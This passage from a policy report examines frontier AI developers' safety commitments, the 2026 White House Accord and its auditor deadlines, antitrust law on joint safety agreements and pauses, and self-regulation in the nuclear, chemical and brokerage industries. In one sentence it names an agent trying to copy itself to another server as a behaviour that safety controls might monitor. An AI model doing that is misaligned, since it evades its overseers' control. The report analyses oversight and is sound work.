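AI developers can't yet put numbers on many of their risks, whereas industries such as aviation have decades of accident data. A score of 35% may therefore partly reflect the state of the science. But Stelling and colleagues also found that companies generally did not state a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate, or the level of capability that would make them pause development. Without these thresholds, it is hard to show that a company has broken its Seoul promise to stop.

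The Seoul commitments also make no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful, yet Anthropic's revised policy and OpenAI's framework both allow for what competitors do. Neither company has necessarily broken the commitments, because each decides for itself which risks are intolerable.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a report on its safety until some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google had called the first version experimental and maintained that it was keeping its commitments. No body was responsible for deciding who was right, so the dispute ended without a ruling.

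California has made part of the Seoul promise law. Large frontier developers there must now publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. They can no longer quietly drop their frameworks, but they still choose how much to spend on carrying them out.

### A clause about resources in Europe

The agreement that deals most directly with safety investment is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty.

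Under that chapter, a company's management must make sure that the people responsible for managing severe risks get appropriate resources, including staff, money and computing power. These are three of the four parts of safety investment. The code covers the fourth, time before release, indirectly by requiring a company to assess a model's risks before putting it on the market.

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. This gives "appropriate" more force than "sufficient" had in Seoul, though neither word comes with a number. A regulator can ask what a safety team requested and what it received. If the team asked for 500 chips to test a model and got 50, the company would need an explanation. A regulator would find it much harder to show that a company devoting 6% of its compute to safety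 should devote 10%, because the code sets no percentage.

### The White House Accord

The calls for pacing in September 2026 led to a White House meeting on the 29th that produced the Accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia sells most of the chips the others use. Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

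The Accord has four steps:

1. Each company adopts controls that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of its models.
2. It gives an internal team enough authority to make sure that models don't hack into or gain improper access to computer systems.
3. Outside assessors examine what the company is doing.
4. An independent committee of the board reviews progress reports on the controls.

The second step was timely. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, published the same day, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who saw a problem coming but lacked the power to make anyone act. An agreement that gave such people authority could improve safety without much extra spending, but the Accord leaves each company to decide how much authority is enough.

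None of the four steps limits the speed of development, although several signatories had called for such limits two weeks earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". After the meeting, Amodei said that ways of dealing with the risks were "still under discussion", and Zuckerberg called the agreement a start.

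### Who would enforce it?

The White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is fair, but the difficulty is also a reason to want embedded evaluators.

Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics" would reduce the risks. The Accord provides none of these, and at most adds a little reputational pressure on a company that has no auditor when all the others do.

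On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission were to head it. The chairman's appointment is relevant because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that falsely told the public it had hired an auditor might have a legal problem, even though failing to hire one would break no law.

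### The first deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed some, which the White House then published. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
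| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The agreement is still "nonbinding" even with these dates, according to the news site Semafor, which first reported them and is quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). But the dates make some failures easy to spot, because by early January anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name and a copy of its plan.

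It will be much harder to tell whether a company has done these things well. If Anthropic assigned 20 people to the internal team at $1 million each and paid an auditor $5 million, it would spend $25 million, or about 0.13% of its yearly research budget at the early 2026 rate. If it moved those 20 people from an existing safety team, only the auditor's $5 million would be new spending. A company could meet every December deadline this way while its safety share stayed the same or fell.

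Because these steps are easy to take, rivals also learn less from them. The best evidence that a rival will be careful is a step that a careless company would not bother to take. Almost any of these companies would hire an auditor if the White House asked publicly, but letting the auditor delay a release would be more convincing.

The standards for the controls are also incomplete. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor. One company might include an agent that tries to copy itself to another server while another covers only help with weapons, and both could announce in January that they had met their own minimum standards.

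On 4 December the Frontier Model Forum announced a technical committee for the Accord. An obvious task for the committee would be to write a common definition of the critical areas, which would make the six sets of standards comparable. But the companies might settle for a definition that covers only what the least careful of them already monitors.

### The auditors

Hiring outside auditors is potentially the most valuable step, because nearly all the earlier promises relied on companies to report on themselves. But the deadline is only for hiring them. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire one on 31 December and release two new models before the first report arrived.

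The companies also choose and pay their own auditors. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the Accord, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and so would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The question is still a good one, because an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to avoid a damaging finding, and a company that dislikes strict auditors can look for a more lenient one.

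The planned Standards Authority might help by certifying auditors, but it would come too late for the first round, because the companies have to hire auditors by the end of December and the Authority may not launch until early 2027. The three companies founding it would also be certifying their own auditors, unless the Authority were independent enough to refuse an auditor they liked.

For anyone who wants more spent on safety, what the auditors are asked to check will probably matter more than who they are. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that a monitoring team exists. Judging whether the team has enough people and compute to read what the company's agents are doing would require a view on the budget, and might produce the first independent figure for what a developer spends on safety. The Accord's published deadlines don't require that assessment, but a company could still request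 it.

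## Does competition law allow such agreements?

Competition (antitrust) law probably allows most of what frontier developers have agreed to so far. Agreements that would stop them from racing are much riskier legally, because rivals who promise not to get ahead of each other look a lot like a cartel.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only the unreasonable ones, which they identify in two ways.

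Most agreements come under the rule of reason, which means a court studies the market and weighs the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means the court condemns them without hearing any justification. The main ones are agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or limit output. If two developers that each charge $20 a month for a chatbot agreed to charge $25, they would lose in court even if they could prove that all of the extra $5 went to safety research.

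Limiting output is as bad as fixing prices, because buyers pay more when every producer makes less. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn such limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts may use the rule of reason if they have little experience of a type of arrangement, or if the product can't exist without some cooperation. A sports league needs common rules, for instance, so the Court used the rule of reason for the NCAA's limits on televised college football, though it still ruled against the NCAA.

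Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A company doesn't violate it by slowing down on its own or by independently copying a rival's safety framework, so a race to the top on safety is legal under it. But an agreement needn't be written down, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and customers can all sue. Customers who win get three times what they lost. If 10 million subscribers had each lost $2 a month of value for six months, the companies would owe them $360 million. A company's lawyers therefore have to consider possible lawsuits from states and customers, as well as whether the current administration approves of a plan.

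### Can companies argue that competition is dangerous?

The obvious defence of a safety agreement is that competition was making everyone less safe. The Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price, and the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, bad designs that endangered the public.

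The Court didn't need to decide whether this was true, because Congress had already judged that competition produces better goods and services as well as lower prices. The Court held that judges can't exempt an industry because competition there seems harmful, and it called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Even under the rule of reason, courts count only benefits to competition.

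The main economic argument for coordination among AI developers is that competition causes them to underspend on safety. A court following *Professional Engineers* could not treat that as a reason to allow an agreement, although an economist could.

Companies can still argue that a safety agreement improves competition. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common test could help them compare models and give developers a reason to compete on safety. This argument is fairly strong for agreements on tests and disclosure, but weak for a promise not to build something.

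*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. The engineers could have made much the same argument about a badly designed bridge, which endangers drivers who had no part in buying it, though a bridge could do far less harm.

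### Four agreements, from safest to riskiest

Sharing safety findings carries the least legal risk. If one developer tells another about a trick that defeats a model's refusals, both products improve and nobody sells less. Felstead thinks sharing incident reports and attacking each other's models to find weaknesses are unlikely to raise serious concerns.

The danger is that companies will also reveal other information, such as prices or release dates. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, gives the example of Agri Stats, an information exchange for meat processors that recently settled a Justice Department case. It had allegedly spread sensitive information that enabled producers to raise prices and reduce output. A safety warning could cause a milder version of this problem, since telling a rival what an unreleased model can do also tells it how good the model is. In 2025 OpenAI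 and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have left out unreleased models because they feared regulators.

A common testing standard would normally come under the rule of reason too. The main risk is that the companies writing it will use it to keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give antitrust immunity to a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and its allies had packed a fire-safety association's meeting with voters to keep plastic conduit out of the association's code. An AI standard could require developers to be able to switch off every copy of a model, which no open-weight developer can do. There are decent safety reasons for such a rule, but companies that keep their weights private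 would also profit from it. Publishing test results is legally safer than agreeing not to release any model below a pass mark, because a pass mark starts to limit output.

An agreed minimum safety share is harder to assess, and no court seems to have ruled on anything quite like it. The companies could describe it as a promise to make better products. But if research compute is scarce, a promise to use at least 10% of it for safety is also a promise to use no more than 90% for everything else. A plaintiff could call that a cap on innovation. The companies would reply that each of them could still buy as much compute as it liked.

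A court would probably apply the rule of reason, but *Professional Engineers* would then rule out the most natural justification, that competition would lead each company to spend too little on safety. A minimum in dollars or staff would be somewhat safer legally than a minimum share of the research budget, because it would not restrict the rest of that budget. It would also help if companies showed their budgets to an auditor rather than to each other.

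A joint pause is the riskiest, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products. The Justice Department has also gone after agreements to slow down a technology before, as it did with car makers and pollution controls in 1969. Felstead thinks a pause may be the most valuable form of safety cooperation, and applies the law to each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing:

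- If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is little risk, because there is no agreement.
- If the companies sign a contract that says when they must pause, a court could well condemn it per se.
- If each company signs separately with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, because an independent body applies objective tests. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
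- If a law requires the pause, the companies don't violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove there is an agreement. A voluntary pause has none of these features, so it is the legally safest version and the least likely to hold.

OpenAI's charter promise has a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing with a leading project on its own, but it also promised to start assisting that project, and the assistance would presumably need the other developer's consent. Felstead thinks a court might treat the resulting arrangement as an agreement to limit output.

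### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money.

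*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a complaint based on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. They also cite a statement three days later by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They are asking for triple damages and an injunction.

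They object to what they call the "shortcut" of the companies agreeing among themselves. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The terms of the alleged agreement are hard to identify because the replies to Amodei contained none. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough. Lehane's statement probably helps the plaintiffs most, because it describes contact between the companies, but companies can work together on safety for weeks without agreeing to slow down. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something.

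In early October, Levine (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not certified a class, so subscribers had nothing to file. No ruling had been reported by early December. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' internal messages, which may worry executives more than the damages.

Anthropic's November delay is easier to defend because the company announced it as its own decision, though the plaintiffs could still argue it was Anthropic's part of a deal.

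The same legal theory is a serious problem for matching commitments. A company that says "we will if you will" is making an offer, which a rival can accept just by acting. The company could face legal action even if no rival accepts. In 2006 the coupon publisher Valassis settled FTC charges that it had used a call with investors to invite its main competitor to end a price war. A promise to spend more on safety is very different from a price deal, but a cautious lawyer would want the government involved before a company announced such a promise.

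### Does safety work need a waiver?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies "or at least" enabled them, and that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin. The plaintiffs now argue that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's reply shows they went ahead anyway.

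Amodei and Altman could both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. The evaluations, auditors and shared standards that Altman supported would mostly come under the rule of reason. Amodei also wants developers to agree to limit the rate of progress, and they would need protection for that. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, takes a view close to Altman's, that companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

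A waiver from the antitrust agencies would not have stopped the subscribers' lawsuit. The agencies can promise not to sue, but only Congress can take away customers' right to sue. Informal encouragement from officials protects companies even less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew about their scheme and tacitly approved it. The White House Accord therefore doesn't protect its signatories from antitrust claims, although an agreement to hire auditors carries little antitrust risk.

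Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. But Senator Josh Hawley said in September that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request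 a ruse.

Suspicion of a broad exemption from competition law is reasonable, because companies could use it to agree on prices or hinder open-weight developers. There is less reason to suspect a request for a narrow exemption, because even a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would have to ask for legal protection first.

### Legal routes that already exist

Companies can reduce the risk in several ways, which differ most in whether they protect against private lawsuits and whether they could cover a pause.

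| Route | What companies get | Protection from private suits | Could it cover a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current intentions | None | Yes, if the department is willing |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason and lower damages | Partial | Not without an amendment |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence against antitrust claims | Yes | Probably, with the president's approval |
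| New agency guidance | An explanation of how the agencies will judge cooperation | None | It could promise the rule of reason |
| Law requiring the conduct | No private agreement to attack | Yes | Yes |

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department before carrying it out. The department answers that it doesn't currently intend to sue or that it will sue, or it declines to say. It can change its mind even after a favourable answer. When Felstead wrote in 2025, frontier developers had apparently never asked for such a letter, possibly because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off than not asking. A letter would suit a common testing standard, because the companies could show the department the exact text.

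The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research ventures and bodies that develop standards. If they notify the government, anyone who sues them under antitrust law can recover only actual losses, not three times that amount, and may have to pay the defendant's legal fees if the suit fails. The act also requires courts to apply the rule of reason to work such as running experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research results under a contract.

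It excludes agreements that restrict how members sell their products, and generally those that restrict their research outside the venture. So it would suit a joint safety laboratory, where developers pool compute, much better than a promise by each developer to spend 10% of its own compute on safety. Felstead proposes amending it to allow time-limited pauses in response to specific dangers, subject to outside review.

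Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives much stronger protection. It lets the president consult companies and approve voluntary agreements that help provide for the national defence, and it gives companies that carry out these agreements a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Preventing AI agents from attacking power grids or hospitals could plausibly count as national defence. But using Section 708 depends on the president, and Trump has rejected calls to regulate the pace of AI.

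New agency guidance may come sooner. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they considered out of date. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) describes the inquiry into a replacement that they opened in February. The agencies were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

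The old guidelines had a safe zone for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Two of the five frontier developers could perhaps have used it, but all five together could not, so restoring the guidelines unchanged wouldn't help an industry-wide agreement much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies for guidance specifically on AI safety and security. A comment published by the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, asked them to cover coordination on standards and safety testing. Ferguson dissented from the decision to withdraw the old guidelines, so he may be more open to new ones than to an exemption.

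Felstead would base the rules for sharing information on a narrower law. In 2015 Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cybersecurity threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models. The draft would cover a warning about a dangerous capability, and perhaps some help dealing with it.

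A law requiring developers to slow down would solve the antitrust problem most completely. If Congress adopted the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, companies would have to obey it and would need no agreement with each other. They can also campaign for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

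### What antitrust experts prefer

For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate AI developers in advance, saying they had shown they lack the right incentives.

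A third expert raised the problem from *Professional Engineers*. Judging an agreement that suppresses competition for the sake of safety requires weighing lost competition against a different kind of benefit, which the case arguably forbids. The expert doubted that agencies have the skill to do this, and worried that if they tried, companies would ask them to weigh many other social goals. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops.

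The Chamber chose the panel and did not publish a count of the answers, so the answers are only a rough guide to specialist opinion. Guidance would be enough for sharing findings and using common tests, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It would help much less with a joint pause, because courts don't have to follow it and customers could still sue.

### European law

European Union law also bans agreements that restrict competition, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under a written exception, an agreement can be lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the last condition. A separate general exemption covers some joint research but not limits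 on output. A common standard could also be a problem if companies treated it as a ceiling. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield analysed AI cooperation under EU law in a 2021 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, before the current argument about pacing. They considered proposals that included sharing unusually large profits from AI and helping a rival in order to avoid a race. They found tensions with competition law, but thought companies could reduce many of them by designing the cooperation carefully. That is more encouraging for shared research and testing than for a pause, which works only by limiting what companies build.

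## What do other industries' safety agreements show?

Companies in several other industries have made joint arrangements to deal with dangers from their own products or plants. Some of these arrangements probably led companies to spend more on safety, while others helped them delay doing so. The five in the table differ in who checked each company's work and what could happen to a company that skimped on safety.

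| Arrangement | Who checked | What a careless company risked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | The institute, with staff from other utilities | A bad grade in front of its peers, dearer insurance, a government shutdown | Fewer unexpected shutdowns and no second Three Mile Island |
| Responsible Care (chemicals), from the late 1980s | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Expulsion, in theory | Fewer accidents in the early years, but more pollution |
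| FINRA (stockbroking), from 2007 | FINRA's own examiners | Fines, or losing the right to trade | Many penalties, but no non-members to compare |
| Car makers' work on pollution controls, 1953–69 | Nobody | Nothing | Delay, according to the government |
| Tobacco Industry Research Committee, from 1954 | Nobody | Nothing | Decades of manufactured doubt |

Few researchers have seen these companies' safety budgets, so most of the evidence is about accidents and pollution. These are only a rough guide to spending, because a company can spend more on safety and still have a year with many accidents or high pollution.

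### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check how well each one ran its plants. Every US utility with a nuclear plant now belongs to it (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years. Its teams include people who do the same jobs elsewhere, so a control room supervisor from one utility may spend a week or two watching the supervisors at another. The team compares what it sees with INPO's standards, briefs the utility's chief executive in person and gives the plant a numerical grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the other chief executives at a private conference. James Ellis, who ran INPO until 2012, says that grades, confidentiality,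 pressure from the industry and insurance rates help hold a plant to account.

Confidentiality probably makes plant staff franker with inspectors, but it also keeps people who live near a badly run plant from seeing its grade. Showing the grades to chief executives matters for spending because chief executives control the money. A plant manager who has asked for more maintenance staff for years is more likely to get them after the chief executive has done badly in front of every other chief executive in the industry.

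Utilities accepted all this because an accident at any plant would hurt them all. That is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, gives the same explanation in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* and notes that the utilities gave INPO "ample authority to bring pressure for change".

The utilities also share financial losses. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of every reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a financial stake in how well other utilities run their plants. The blogger Devanney calls this a "suicide pact" and thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Camacho reports more cautiously that insurers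 use INPO's standards as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

Rees thought that INPO also needed the NRC behind it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote his description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They write that INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

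Peer pressure alone was not enough to fix the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant for years, but it didn't change enough. In March 1987 the NRC closed it after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and its two top executives soon left. With the plant earning nothing, the utility responded much faster than it had to INPO's earlier criticism.

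INPO's record looks good. According to Camacho, the United States hasn't had a nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, and Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Nieh isn't a fully independent judge, because the NRC and INPO work closely together and jointly prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). But a 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That helps explain why utilities keep paying for INPO, since an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

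It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and all the utilities joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this problem is common in industries with few companies. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure.

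INPO is now having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of the nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor, only one had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC planned to reduce its inspections, which Nieh justified partly by the strength of the industry's safety culture. If Rees was right that INPO's influence depends on the threat of NRC action, fewer inspections may weaken that culture.

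### The chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already poor, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably. Most people did not distinguish between companies, so even careful companies suffered for others' mistakes. The industry's main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

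The codes contained over 100 management practices but required no specific results. One required companies to keep reducing waste and pollution but set no amount, and King and Lenox note that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

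King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They covered 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

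Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. This makes sense if membership helps hide a bad record, because companies with bad records gain the most from looking like everyone else. Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Members were improving no faster than they had before the programme, while the rest of the industry sped up.

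The evidence that membership made companies worse was fairly weak. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test had little data, though, because it depended on the few companies that joined or left. Members might also have improved more slowly because of the kind of company that joins. A company with old plants that are hard to clean up could join to get help, and then improve slowly because of its plants rather than the programme.

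Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, since it has to do some of the work anyway. But the pressure shouldn't directly change what Dow does in Louisiana, so it can help show how membership affects a plant there. The method assumes that Dow doesn't use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant cheaply.

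*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership in the industry's self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Average pollution was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of the average decline.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction less than a quarter as large, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

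One explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. A manager who learns from another member how to prevent explosions will probably use the method without anyone checking. Sharing knowledge seems to have been enough where safety measures saved companies at least as much as they cost, but the codes failed when companies had to bear a net cost.

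### What happened when the auditors arrived

From 2005 the association required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor and renew its certificate every three years. This should have dealt with the programme's most obvious weakness, which was that companies were poor at showing their work even when asked. In 1998 campaigners asked member plants for safety information that the codes required them to share, and only 25% were willing and able to provide it (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014, *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*).

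The audits made no measurable difference. *Third‐Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

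The audit criteria probably explain much of this. An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), describes the certificate as evidence that a company has a management system for setting goals and reviewing progress. A company could pass with a well-documented system and a modest goal. There was also less for a voluntary programme to add, because government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

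The draft also cites better results from ISO 14001, an international certificate for environmental management. Two careful studies found that certified plants cut pollution more than others did. Most of those plants chose to get certified, whereas Responsible Care required certification of every member. An audit may help a company that already wants to improve but have little effect on a reluctant one.

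Outsiders also had a seat in Responsible Care, through a public advisory panel that the association set up and then abolished in 2000. A philosopher who sat on the panel for seven years writes in Gadfly's *Environmental Ethics* that self-regulation brought some public benefit but not nearly enough.

### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares and bonds for customers. Unlike INPO and Responsible Care, it gets its power from federal law. Almost any firm that acts as a broker for the public must join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't leave and keep trading.

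FINRA's examiners inspect members' records, and its disciplinary panels can fine, suspend or expel a firm. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty so far. One of the charges was that Robinhood had not properly supervised the technology its customers relied on, which failed during the market turmoil of March 2020. Penalizing a firm for that is close to penalizing it for spending too little on safety. FINRA also requires each firm's chief executive to certify every year that the firm has processes for checking its own compliance, so chief executives can't easily claim they never considered the issue.

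The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept their profit on each trade high. The SEC investigated the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, and concluded that the association had failed to police its members. In 1996 the association agreed to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of somebody making an industry body spend more.

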